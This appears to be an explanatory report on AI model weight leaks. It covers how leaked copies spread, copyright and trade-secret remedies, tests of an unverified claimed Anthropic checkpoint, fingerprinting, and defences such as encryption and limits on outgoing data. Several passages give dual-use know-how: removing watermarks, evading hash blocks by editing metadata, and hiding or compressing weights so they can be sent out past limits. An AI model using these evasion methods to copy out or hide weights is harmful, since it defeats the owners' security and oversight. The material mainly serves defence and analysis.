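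Because a GGUF file contains the settings and vocabulary as well as the weights, people could run Miqu immediately. Some converted the compressed weights back to 16 bits to make further training easier, which made the files about three times as large but didn't restore the lost accuracy. These conversions and the models people built from them were further copies outside the original account.

### Why each recipient adds risk

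A developer may have good reasons to share weights before or instead of publishing them. Outside testers can find faults, customers can run the model on their own machines, and software projects can prepare to support it. Willison, in *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, praised Alibaba for working with almost all the popular programs for running models so that they supported Qwen3 on its first day. One of them had added the necessary code three weeks earlier. Some tests need only a configuration file and random numbers in place of the weights, but checking the model's answers requires the real weights.

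If each of *n* recipients has the same chance *p* of leaking the files in a year, and they behave independently, then the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk grows as follows:

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Some recipients are more careful than others. Twenty organisations that each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights have a combined chance of about 2%, while a single careless one might have a 5% chance. A developer that chooses its recipients well can therefore share with many of them at less risk than the table shows. The recipients' risks are also not fully independent, because several may use the same cloud provider or the same faulty software.

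The risk of a leak depends on how many people and machines can read the files, so the number of organisations can also be misleading. Mistral had only a few early customers, but the leak came from an employee of one of them. If 50 customers each let 20 employees open the files, a thousand people have access. Even if each person has only an independent 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

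Each new recipient also makes a leak harder to trace. When everybody has the same files, a leaked copy has the same hash as all the others, so a match proves that the files are genuine but doesn't show who leaked them. The developer's download logs don't show this either, because every recipient appears in them. With a hundred recipients, the developer may have to ask all of them for their own logs, and some won't have any.

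One way to trace a leak is to give each recipient a slightly different copy. The developer could choose ten weights out of 70 billion and, for each recipient, change a different combination of them by an amount too small to affect the model's answers. Ten weights, each either changed or unchanged, give 2¹⁰ or 1,024 different patterns. When a copy leaks, the developer compares it with the original to find the pattern and looks up which recipient was given it.

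A mark this simple is easy to destroy. Quantization, which rounds the weights, would probably remove it, and so would further training. Two recipients who compared their files could find the marked weights and overwrite them. Marking many thousands of weights makes the mark less likely to be lost by accident. The developer can also train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and this kind of mark may survive rounding. Each recipient's marked file has a different hash, so the developer has to keep a separate record for every recipient.

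Mensch said that the leaked Miqu files had a watermark even though they were quantized. He did not say how it worked or whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer. Even a watermark that survives identifies only the copy. It would be the same whether the recipient leaked the copy on purpose, lent it to a contractor, or had it stolen.

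## Copies, takedowns and false leaks after publication

Closing an open bucket or deleting a repository stops new downloads from that address, but anyone who already has the files can still share them. *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a forum post from the day after Anthropic accidentally published its coding tool's source code, mentions a thousand copies already on GitHub. Small documents spread as quickly. Anthropic closed its website's document store in March 2026 after Fortune warned that the public could read unpublished drafts. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported on March 27, a day after the warning, that the drafts had allegedly surfaced online.

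The large size of weight files slows copying but doesn't prevent it. At one gigabit per second, even a 7.72-terabyte set of files downloads in about 17 hours.

### How copies multiply

The first person to download a model may mirror it (upload the same files to another account or site). Other people then convert it to smaller formats, often on ordinary equipment. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* shrank an open-weight model from 55.56 GB to 20.59 GB using a desktop computer with one high-end graphics card. Qtum Foundation, a group on Hugging Face, offers another conversion of that model in 18 compressed versions and has also converted a DeepSeek model with 1.57 trillion weights.

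Converting a weight file changes its hash, so a hub that blocks uploads matching the original file's hash won't block smaller converted versions. It also won't block the original if someone adds one character to the `__metadata__` entry in its header.

Torrents, in which downloaders pass pieces of the files to one another, are harder still to stop. A torrent lists a hash for each piece, which each person's software uses to reject damaged or altered pieces. Anyone with a magnet link, a short string of text that identifies the torrent, can join. A website can remove the link, but the people sharing the files can continue without the website.

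Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* describes a service that makes torrents of open models so that they remain available if Hugging Face removes them. The service publishes the SHA-256 hash that Hugging Face lists for each file, so users can check that their copies match. It accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face and automatically picks up popular ones with certain open licences. A private checkpoint that an employee uploaded there by mistake could meet these conditions if its repository was labelled with such a licence.

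A torrent can be downloaded in full only while the people sharing it have all the pieces between them. A 35 GB model is easy to store, but a 7.72 TB model would nearly fill an 8 TB drive. A very large leaked model might therefore disappear from public torrents after a few months, although private copies could remain.

### The first hours

An owner who discovers an exposure usually has to act before knowing whether anyone copied the files. The first step is to close access by making the bucket or repository private, cancelling any signed links and clearing caches, the temporary copies that delivery networks keep to speed up downloads. Some downloads may still finish. Amazon S3, for example, checks a signed link's expiry time when a download starts, so a transfer already under way can continue after the link expires.

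The owner should save the bucket's settings and logs before deleting anything, because investigators will need to know which files were exposed and for how long. Deleting the whole bucket first can destroy that evidence, and it does not remove copies stored elsewhere.

If a leaked key caused the exposure, the owner has to replace it and any other secrets it could reach. On AWS, someone with a stolen key may be able to create temporary keys that last up to 36 hours and keep working after the owner deletes the original. To stop the temporary keys sooner, the owner has to remove the permissions of the user account they came from. An intruder may also have used the stolen key to read other passwords or add a new account, and so may still have access after the owner replaces the key.

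Download logs can then help the owner work out how much of the model was copied. A useful log records the time, the downloader's internet address, the file and the number of bytes sent. If a model has six shards of about 23 GB each, someone who downloaded 138 GB across all six almost certainly has the model, while someone who fetched a few kilobytes from each probably read only the headers. The owner should also add up requests from related addresses, because someone can divide a download among several machines.

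Even a complete log may not identify who downloaded the file, because the IP address may belong to a rented server or a privacy service. The log also doesn't record what happens to the file after the download.

A public hub's download counter is a poor measure of how many people have copied the weights. Hugging Face normally counts requests for a small file such as `config.json`, so a repository can show thousands of downloads when only a few people have downloaded the weights.

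### Copyright notices

After someone posted LLaMA's weights online as a torrent in 2023, Meta used copyright notices to get some copies and links removed. In March it sent GitHub a notice about `llama-dl`, a repository with a script that downloaded the weights from another server. GitHub took the repository offline, but the repository had never held the weights, and they were still available through the torrent.

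These takedown notices rely on the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The sender identifies the work and the address of the copy, says it believes in good faith that the copy is unauthorised, and swears that it is authorised to act for the copyright owner. A host that removes the copy promptly avoids liability for what its user uploaded. The user can object with a counter-notice, after which the host restores the files in 10 to 14 business days unless the sender goes to court.

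A takedown notice works well against a large American site with a legal department. The owner can have a copy removed within hours, often without going to a judge. But each notice covers particular addresses, so the owner needs another one for every mirror it finds, and renamed or compressed copies are hard to find. If the file is shared by torrent, the owner could only pursue the people sharing it one by one, possibly in many countries.

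Whether anyone owns copyright in weights is also unsettled. US copyright protects original expression by a human author. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work and expense are not enough, so spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model does not by itself create a copyright.

The argument against copyright protection for weights is that developers choose the data, architecture and training method, but an automatic process sets the numbers. A developer could answer that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long series of machine-produced numbers. But a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, so the programmer's expression is still there in another form. Training produces weights from other people's text, and it is hard to identify the part of the result that expresses the developer's own choices. I think this makes the case against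 protection somewhat stronger under US law, but a court could find the developer's selection of data and methods creative enough.

Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. The European Union has a separate right for databases that required substantial investment, but its top court held in 2004 that the investment must go into collecting existing data rather than creating new data. This may exclude model weights, because the developer creates them.

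If weights have no copyright, a licence such as LLaMA's works only as a contract. It binds the researchers who accepted it, but probably not someone who downloaded the torrent without agreeing to it.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law fits private weights better because it does not require a human author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it by proper means. EU law has a similar test.

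Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. A company that limited access, kept logs and had its staff sign confidentiality agreements could still qualify after one employee accidentally made a bucket public. A company that left its weights in an open bucket for three years despite several warnings would have a much weaker case.

Publication can end trade secret protection even if the owner was careful, because widely available information is no longer secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against further publication of a program for unlocking DVDs, because the program had already spread widely across the internet. It also recognised that a brief or obscure posting might leave a secret intact. Weights that sat unnoticed in a repository for an hour are therefore more likely to keep their protection than weights shared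 for a month on a popular torrent.

The owner of leaked weights has a legal as well as a practical reason to act quickly. While there are still few copies, a court may order known recipients to delete them. Someone who downloads the files knowing that they came from a theft or a mistake can also be liable. Once the weights have spread widely, the person who stole them may still owe damages, but an order against everyone else is much harder to obtain. The training data and methods can remain trade secrets even after the weights become public.

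### What people mean by a leak

News reports use "leak" for different kinds of event. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) was about the Claude Code package, which contained no weights. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as leaked because a group had gained access to it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. The group could reportedly use the model, but there was no report that it had copied the weight files. A company can end that kind of access by closing the route to its servers.

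Owners have confirmed that some leaks were genuine. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic confirmed that the model described in its exposed drafts existed, as Mistral had done with Miqu. A claimed leak is harder to judge when the owner says nothing and the person making the claim is anonymous.

### The Numbat upload

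By the start of November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, was claiming to have weights from Anthropic. In *numbat*, the user described them as a checkpoint from the company's next large training run, taken before pre-training ended. The model supposedly had about 14 trillion weights in 772 shards. The user invited people to mirror the files and would not say where they came from.

凤凰网's *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), an article on a large Chinese news site, announced a leak in its headline on November 3, but according to its text, nobody had independently verified that the weights were Anthropic's. Neither the article nor the repository's description included a statement from the company. The repository is therefore useful mainly as an example of how to examine an unverified claim.

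The description lists a total of 7,720,300,817,720 bytes and weights in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. In NVFP4, each group of 16 weights shares one scale, a number that sets their overall magnitude. The 16 weights take 8 bytes and the scale takes 1, so each group needs 9 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. Published NVFP4 models use slightly more because some tensors stay at 16 bits. For example, *Behemoth-128B-v3* stores 125 billion weights in 75.0 GB, or 4.8 bits per weight.

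| Check | Calculation | Result | burner22's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 7.72 trillion bytes × 16 ÷ 9 | 13.7 trillion | About 14 trillion |
| Average shard | 7.72 TB ÷ 772 | 10.0 GB | Under 10.6 GB |
| Progress through training | 1.83 million ÷ 1.96 million steps | 93% | "Mid-pretraining" |
| Amazon Trainium2 chips needed to hold the files | 7,720 GB ÷ 96 GB | 81 | About 85 |

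These figures mostly agree, but the Hugging Face page displayed 6.8 trillion parameters, about half the claimed number. Software often packs two 4-bit weights into one byte and labels the result as 8-bit numbers, so a program that counts each packed byte as one weight would get half the true figure. Eight of every nine bytes hold packed weights, so such a program would count 6.86 trillion, or about 6.8 trillion if roughly 1% of the file holds 16-bit tensors instead.

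This explanation works only if the hub leaves the scales out of its count. But according to *leviathan-19t*, a repository made to test the hub's limits, Hugging Face adds up the entries of every tensor listed in the headers, which would give about 7.7 trillion with the scales included. burner22 told readers that shards were still uploading, so the hub may instead have counted only about 680 of the 772. Either way, the mismatch is not evidence of a fake, because a real checkpoint in the same format could produce it.

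The matching figures are not evidence of a genuine leak either. Anyone can choose a number of weights, work out the file sizes and write a description that fits. Several people have done so openly, as a joke or an experiment:

- *leviathan-19t* has headers that declare 19 trillion weights, in a model that its maker says contains nothing.
- *vacuum 16t* has 16.5 trillion weights, all zero. Its maker found that giant tensors keep the list of names short, so the index file takes 263 KB instead of 1.04 GB.
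- Solenopsisbot, in *NullNet Mini*, published 1.2 quadrillion zeros in 10,000 valid safetensors shards.

Such a repository also needs very little space on Hugging Face. In *🚩 Report*, Anuragog311 complained that an all-zero model was wasting storage. Someone explained in reply that its files appear to total nearly 10 TB but take up only 28 MB on the site's servers, which store repeated data just once. A more careful forger could fill a single 10 GB shard with believable numbers and reuse them under 772 different headers.

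The user gave three other reasons to believe the claim. The first was that the name "numbat" appeared in a comment in the leaked Claude Code source. If that is true, it shows only that the uploader had read a file that thousands of other people could read. The second was that the design matched what one would expect of Anthropic's next model. 凤凰网 suggested that its combination of two techniques, GDN and MLA, was probably Anthropic's own secret method. But other researchers had published both techniques by the end of 2024, so anyone could have put them in a configuration file.

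The last reason was that the 4-bit numbers and their scales fit together correctly in every shard. Random numbers would also pass that check if a forger ran them through ordinary conversion software.

The user said that Anthropic's staff convert checkpoints to NVFP4 to test them on Trainium2 chips. This is odd because Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its own chips, and Trainium2 has no built-in support for 4-bit calculations. A company could still store weights in NVFP4 and expand them when loading, so the mismatch is only a weak reason for doubt.

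### Testing the numbers

A tester can start by downloading only one megabyte from the middle of each shard, 772 MB in total, which would quickly reveal a model made of zeros or of the same block repeated. The tester should read the weights with the safetensors library and not run the repository's Python scripts, which could contain malware.

If the numbers vary, the next step is to see whether they look trained or merely random. One test uses singular values, which measure how strongly a table of numbers can stretch the vectors it multiplies. For a table with *m* rows and *n* columns of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, the largest singular value is close to:

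σ × (√*m* + √*n*)

With 4,096 rows, 4,096 columns and σ = 0.02, the limit is 0.02 × (64 + 64) = 2.56. A trained table with the same overall spread normally has several singular values well above this. Storing the weights in 4 bits adds some noise but does not hide such a large difference.

The table that turns tokens into vectors can also help identify a fake. In a trained model, the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are much closer together than those for two unrelated words, which isn't the case in one filled with random numbers. These tests can expose a crude fake using only one or two shards, but a forger can pass them by copying tensors from an open-weight model.

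### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a measurable trait that can show whether two models are related. The simplest method compares the weights directly, which works on unchanged copies but is less reliable after a forger reorders or retrains the weights.

*FNF* (2026) describes a method that compares models by their activity instead. The researchers feed the same text to two models and record which neurons in each tend to respond together. Reordering the neurons changes their positions in the file, but the same ones still respond together. According to the paper, the method needs no extra training and can identify a copied model even if its layers differ in size from the original's.

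*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, lists further training, merging with another model and distillation among the things that can weaken fingerprints based on internal activity. The choice of test inputs matters too. Vasilakos (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, warns that such methods can also make unrelated models look very similar, and proposes tracking how a model's internal activity changes from one layer to the next. In tests on several model families, this distinguished related from unrelated models and still worked after compression and deliberate attempts to defeat it. Each fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 MB.

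Some fingerprints work better on finished chat models than on unfinished checkpoints. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used the internal pattern associated with refusing requests to identify the origins of 76 modified models with high accuracy. According to the paper, attacks on a model's safety training can defeat this method. It is also less suited to checkpoints from pre-training, which have had no refusal training.

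If the fingerprint of the Numbat weights matched an open-weight model, that would be strong evidence of a fake. If no open model matched, the weights could still come from any private model, and only someone with access to an Anthropic model's weights could check whether they match it.

### Running the model

Actual outputs are difficult to fake because the forger needs a working model. A useful test measures how well the model predicts text too recent to have been in its training data. The description lists a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. A model that guessed at random would need 17 bits of information to correct each guess, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072, while good language models need only around two or three bits on ordinary English.

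This test could run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, although holding all of Numbat in memory would take 97 of them. The model supposedly has 114 layers of about 68 GB each, so the processor could load one layer, run a batch of passages through it, and then load the next. Reading the model's 7.72 terabytes from fast disks at 5 GB per second would take about 26 minutes.

The tester could also repeat the evaluations whose results burner22 included with the files. If the scores matched, the files would at least contain the working model that burner22 described. If the model also predicted new text better than every open-weight model, that would suggest the weights came from a leading private developer, though it would not show which one.

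To identify a model's developer, a tester could compare its outputs with those of a known model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeatedly asks a model for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, and uses the distribution of answers as a fingerprint. *AI说不出的随机数，成了鉴别套壳大模型最好的照妖镜* (数字生命卡兹克, 2026) reports that the study sent 326,000 requests to 165 models. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 strongly favoured 47.

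The method was designed to check whether a paid service is running the model it advertises, and it requires a trusted copy of that model to compare against. Outsiders have no trusted copy of an unreleased checkpoint. A model without post-training also might not follow the instruction to answer in one word.

### Watermarks and the owner's records

An owner can test a suspected leak much more easily than anyone else. If it has watermarked the weights, it can check for the mark directly. Some researchers also call these marks fingerprints. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints still worked after compression and mostly survived further training on two public datasets.

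Secret questions can give very strong evidence of where a model came from. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected answer to each question, it has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of answering five independent questions correctly. But the owner has to add the watermark before the leak, and a watermark added at the end of training will be missing from earlier checkpoints.

The owner can also compare hashes. A match with a private checkpoint would be practically conclusive. The leaker may have converted the weights or split them into different shards, however, so a mismatch would prove little. If the hashes differ, the owner can decode a sample of the weights and calculate its correlation with the same tensors in its own copy. For a million pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation would typically be about 0.001, positive or negative. A 4-bit copy of the same weights should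 have a correlation above 0.9. Anthropic could run this test on Numbat in minutes by downloading at most a few megabytes.

The public would still have to rely on the owner's account of the result. A company may want to deny an embarrassing leak, or say nothing so that fewer people look for the files. Even sending a copyright notice can reveal that a leak is real, because the company has to state that it believes the files are a copy of its work. An owner could make its statement easier to check by publishing dated hashes of its checkpoints in advance, which would reveal nothing about the weights. If a leaked file later matched one of the hashes, anyone could confirm the match.

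## Access controls, encryption and limits on outgoing data

The owner of a weight file can do very little about copies once they are in circulation, so the useful protections are those in place before the file leaks. For a private file, the first are the access rules on the storage that holds it, followed by the permissions of the people and programs that use it. Encryption, limits on how much data can leave, and alarms come next.

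### Blocks on public access

A storage bucket often becomes public because an employee writes one careless access rule. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer a setting that overrides any such rule.

Amazon S3's Block Public Access feature has four settings, according to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*. Two reject new rules that would allow public access, and the other two override existing ones. An owner can turn the settings on for a single bucket, but anyone who can edit that bucket's policy could use it to give themselves permission to turn them off. AWS therefore recommends turning on all four for the whole account.

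A large company may have hundreds of AWS accounts, and a research team may open a new one for a single experiment. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025) announced that one policy can control the Block Public Access setting for every account in an organisation, including accounts created later. The accounts cannot change the setting themselves while the policy is in force, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*.

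The three companies have also made their defaults stricter, mostly for new customers and new storage:

| Service | New storage | Older storage |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | Block Public Access is on for buckets created since April 28, 2023 | The owner may have to turn it on |
| Azure | Accounts created since late 2023 refuse anonymous access | Existing settings stay the same |
| Google Cloud | Buckets are private, but the master switch is off unless someone turns it on | The same |

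The Amazon date comes from *ACCT.08*, a page of AWS security guidance. *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (Chakraborti, 2023) gives September 2023 for accounts that people create on the Azure website and November 2023 for accounts that programs create. Customers can opt out.

Since May 3, 2024, Google Cloud has applied seven security policies to every new organisation, but these do not include public access prevention, its switch for blocking public access. One of the seven limits sharing to members of the customer's own organisation, which should also stop an employee from sharing a bucket with everyone. An administrator can remove that policy with a single command.

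A company that has been training models since 2021 may therefore have old buckets that none of these defaults cover. It can find them with Amazon's Access Analyzer, which lists every bucket that is open to the public or to other accounts.

The master switches that block public access don't disable signed links, according to Google Cloud's *Public access prevention*. Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data through a signed link while their storage account was private, so blocking anonymous access would not have prevented the exposure. Azure has a separate setting that rejects everything signed with the account's own key, which would have disabled the link. Even with that setting on, employees can create links signed with a temporary key, which lasts seven days at most.

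Amazon's definition of "public" also excludes some rules that give outsiders access. A rule that shares a bucket with one named outside account is not public, even if an employee typed the wrong account number. Neither is a rule that admits a fixed range of internet addresses, provided the range is no broader than a "/8" block, which contains about 16.8 million addresses.

The switches override public rules without deleting them. If an administrator turns off the block, even for an afternoon to fix a website, every old public rule under it takes effect again. Turning a block on may not stop access immediately. Google's can take ten minutes to work, and internet caches may keep serving a file for another hour under the default settings.

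### Separate accounts for public files

A company that publishes some of its models needs public storage, so it can't block public access everywhere. Microsoft's *Anonymous read access overview* recommends moving public files to storage accounts that hold nothing else and disallowing anonymous access in all others.

Keeping public models in a separate storage account would have limited the damage from the Microsoft link that exposed 38 terabytes of data, because the account would have contained nothing private. A stranger could still have replaced the models with malicious versions.

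Keeping private and public files in separate accounts means that nobody can publish a file just by changing a setting. Someone has to copy it to the public account, and the company can require a check against its list of approved releases at that point. Separation does not help if an employee copies the wrong folder and nobody checks.

### Narrow and short-lived permissions

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access needed for the job. For a company with one finished model and several unfinished ones, the permissions might be:

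| User | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Server that answers customers | Read the finished model | Read other checkpoints, or change any file |
| Training program | Save checkpoints in its own folder | Read other teams' models |
| Researcher | Run tests on a checkpoint inside the company's systems | Download it to a laptop |
| Release program | Read the release folder and upload to the hub | Read any other folder |

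The Hugging Face token that Wiz found in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models, whereas a token limited to one repository would have exposed only one. The release program in the table could not read checkpoints, so it could not have uploaded a parent folder full of them.

Cloud services can also give a program a temporary key that works for about an hour and is then replaced automatically. The xAI key on GitHub still worked almost two months after the first warning, whereas a one-hour key would probably have expired before anyone read that warning. Google's policies for new organisations stop staff from creating permanent keys for the accounts that programs use. Temporary keys do not help much against an intruder who controls the machine, because the intruder can use each new key the machine requests.

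A private repository on a model hub keeps out strangers, but not someone with a leaked token or an intruder in the hub's own systems. Gating a repository helps the owner choose who downloads the files. On Hugging Face, the owner can approve each request by hand or let the site approve everyone who accepts the terms. Gating also records who agreed to the licence, which may help in a later contract dispute. However, approving each recipient doesn't control what happens to the files after they are downloaded, as the LLaMA leak showed.

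### Approval by two people

Two-person approval prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such system, one of more than 100 new controls the company introduced around the release of Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access identifies themselves with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and access expires automatically after a limited time.

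This protects against the theft of one employee's account. Suppose, as an illustration, that each account with access has an independent 1% chance of falling into an intruder's hands in a year, and that any two accounts together are enough to reach the weights:

| People with access | Chance of losing at least one account | Chance of losing at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% |

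Two-person approval works much better when few people have access. It cuts the risk by a factor of more than 20 for a group of ten, but by less than three for a group of a hundred. The last column somewhat overstates the danger, because an intruder would have to control both accounts at the same time.

Two-person approval is weaker when two employees cooperate or an approver clicks "yes" without reading the request. Anthropic's standard covers only what it calls basic insiders, meaning staff with no access to systems that process weights. It excludes insiders who have such access or can request it. The approval step makes theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that it stops them.

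Human approval can't cover every use of the weights. The servers that answer customers need the weights all day and can't wait for a person to approve access each time they restart. Many of those servers belong to other companies. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval before anyone deploys a model.

### Encryption in storage

Cloud services encrypt stored files automatically. According to AWS's *Protecting data with encryption*, S3 encrypts every new file in every bucket by default. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk from the data centre, but it doesn't stop a stranger from reading them in an open bucket.

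If a bucket's rules let anyone read its files, S3 decrypts a weight shard with a key that Amazon manages and sends the readable weights to whoever requests them. *Yes S3 now encrypts objects by default*, a 2023 article on the blog theburningmonk, warns that this encryption also doesn't protect data when access keys are published by accident.

The article recommends a key that the customer controls. S3 then decrypts a file only for someone who has permission both to use the key and to read the file. An anonymous requester has no identity that could be given permission to use the key, so the request fails even if the bucket is public. In AWS re:Post's *How to make S3 bucket with CMK public?*, a customer who wanted to publish such a bucket could not, even after trying to give everyone access to the key.

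| Who has what | Amazon's default key | Key controlled by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a disk from the data centre | Cannot read the weights | Cannot read the weights |
| Stranger reading a public bucket | Can read them | Cannot read them |
| Someone with a leaked key that can read files but not decrypt them | Can read them | Cannot read them |
| Someone with a leaked key that can do both | Can read them | Can read them |
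| Someone with a signed link from an employee who can do both | Can read them | Can read them |

A customer-controlled encryption key adds protection against the most common mistake, a storage bucket left open to the public. It helps only if different people hold the permission to read the stored files and the permission to decrypt with the key. If an administrator gives every researcher both, anyone who obtains one researcher's leaked credentials can read the weights. As with all storage encryption, a file is unencrypted once someone has downloaded it.

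### Encryption inside the file

Encryption built into a weight file stays in place when someone copies the file. The safetensors format has no built-in encryption, but *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension that adds it.

A CryptoTensors file has the same layout as a safetensors file. The header remains readable, so software can still find individual tensors, and each encrypted tensor is as long as the original. The program that saves the file encrypts each tensor with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with one master key. It stores the encrypted keys in the header's `__metadata__` entry, along with rules on who may use the model and a digital signature for the header.

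To open the file, a program goes through these steps:

1. It looks in the header for the encryption entries. If there are none, it loads the file as ordinary safetensors.
2. It fetches the public part of the signing key and checks the signature, which reveals any change to the header.
3. It checks the rules that apply to the local machine, such as a list of approved devices.
4. It asks a key service for the master key. The service checks the signature and its own set of rules before sending the key.
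5. It decrypts each tensor when the model first needs it.

An ordinary safetensors loader will open the file without an error but read the encrypted tensors as meaningless numbers. The header also holds a short check value for each encrypted tensor, so the new loader, unlike an ordinary one, can detect an altered weight.

The extra information takes up about 0.25 KB per tensor. For the largest model in the tests, Qwen3-32B with 707 tensors, the file grew by only 178 KB. Loading suffered much more:

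| Loading Qwen3-32B | Ordinary safetensors | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| With PyTorch | 1.6 seconds | 95 seconds |
| With NumPy, a library for numerical work | 41 seconds | 95 seconds |

With PyTorch, the encrypted model also needed about three times as much memory while loading. Most of the delay came from copying data between parts of the program. For one tensor of about 300 MB, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, so a program that copied less data could be much faster. Even the current delay hardly matters for a server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it would annoy a researcher who opens dozens of checkpoints a day.

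Users can also encrypt only some tensors. In a test on a smaller model, encrypting 10% of them added about 5% to the time it took to save the model. Zhu and colleagues suggest this for models that a company has fine-tuned from public weights, because the unchanged parts are already public.

Encrypting the tensor data in the file would have made several of the earlier accidents harmless. A stranger who copied encrypted shards from an open bucket, a container image or a mistaken upload could have read the names and shapes of the tensors but not run the model. This protection fails if an employee uploads the master key in the same folder. Zhu and colleagues assume that the key service is secure, and their design does not cover protecting it.

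Encryption gives much weaker protection against people who are allowed to use the model. Once the program has decrypted the weights, they are readable in the computer's memory, and someone who controls that computer could save them to a new file. The employee of an early Mistral customer who leaked Miqu could probably have done this. The key service can refuse a customer's future requests, but it can't take back weights the customer has already decrypted.

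### Encryption while the model runs

A program normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Some methods calculate directly on encrypted numbers, but Zhu and colleagues note that a single pass then takes several minutes even for a model with about 100 million weights. A large language model needs one pass for every token it generates.

Confidential computing is a faster alternative. The model runs in a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the cloud provider's staff. Before releasing the decryption key, the key service checks a signed statement from the hardware that identifies exactly which program is running. This check, called attestation, should prevent an altered program from getting the key.

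The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon is working on it with Anthropic. Confidential computing could let a developer run a closed-weight model on a customer's own machines without giving the customer readable weights, which would address the problem that led to the Miqu leak.

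Jain and colleagues list several weaknesses of confidential computing. It adds roughly 10% to 20% to response times, and most models run without it. A large model runs on many chips, and the protection fails if even one of them is outside it. Current graphics processors control access to their memory but do not encrypt the weights held there, so someone with physical access to the chip might still read them. Jain and colleagues offer their own software to make weights read this way harder to interpret, so they have a reason to stress this last weakness, but the problem follows from how the chips work.

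Confidential computing mainly protects against theft by people with access to the machines. It does not cover files in storage or on public sites, where the known accidents happened.

#### Hardware built to hold weights

A more ambitious proposal, ranked eighth in importance, is the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the calculations with them. It would take in prompts and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights and no operating system for an intruder to take over. If someone opened the case, it would erase its secrets.

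According to Gekker and colleagues, a complete module is probably several years away. Companies that work on tamper-resistant hardware estimate that a case that could resist a well-funded state would take 18 months to four years to develop. The designers would also have to limit the module's loss of speed, perhaps to less than 10%, and find a safe way to update its internal software.

Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because it would still have to return answers. It could make distillation harder by returning only the chosen words, without their probabilities. No one has yet worked out how to limit what answers reveal while keeping them useful.

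### Limits on outgoing data

Large models take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a typical written answer takes only a few kilobytes. In a 2024 post discussed on LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed using this difference as a defence. If a data centre's outgoing connection can carry little more than the customers' answers need, a thief inside cannot send out the weights quickly.

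A busy service sends a lot of data even when outgoing traffic is limited. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of a 1 TB model on a service that sends 1,000 GB a day. An intruder who could use all of that traffic would need one day to steal the weights. The intruder might hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal, so counting bytes is not enough to detect the theft.

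Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's answers. A language model picks each word partly at random, but the random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so the same prompt and seed should produce almost exactly the same answer. A separate, isolated server repeats the calculation and looks for words that the model should not have chosen. This check is faster than writing the answer because the server can process all the words at once.

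Some differences are innocent, since chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. An intruder could hide a little data among them. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the method left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for this. Of 1,000 GB a day, that is 5 GB of unexplained traffic. The time needed is then:

days = size of the copy ÷ unexplained traffic per day

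At 5 GB a day, the 1 TB model would take 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 days to copy out. A copy a quarter of the size would take 50 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression weakens limits on outgoing data because a smaller copy takes less time to transfer.

At the same 5 GB a day, other files would leave much sooner:

| File | Size | Time to leave |
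|---|---|---|
| LoRA add-on | 1 GB | About 5 hours |
| Model with 70 billion weights, 4-bit | 35 GB | 7 days |
| The same model, 16-bit | 140 GB | 28 days |
| Quarter-size copy of the 1 TB model | 250 GB | 50 days |
| 1 TB model | 1,000 GB | 200 days |

The defence works best for the largest models and does almost nothing for a small add-on trained on private data.

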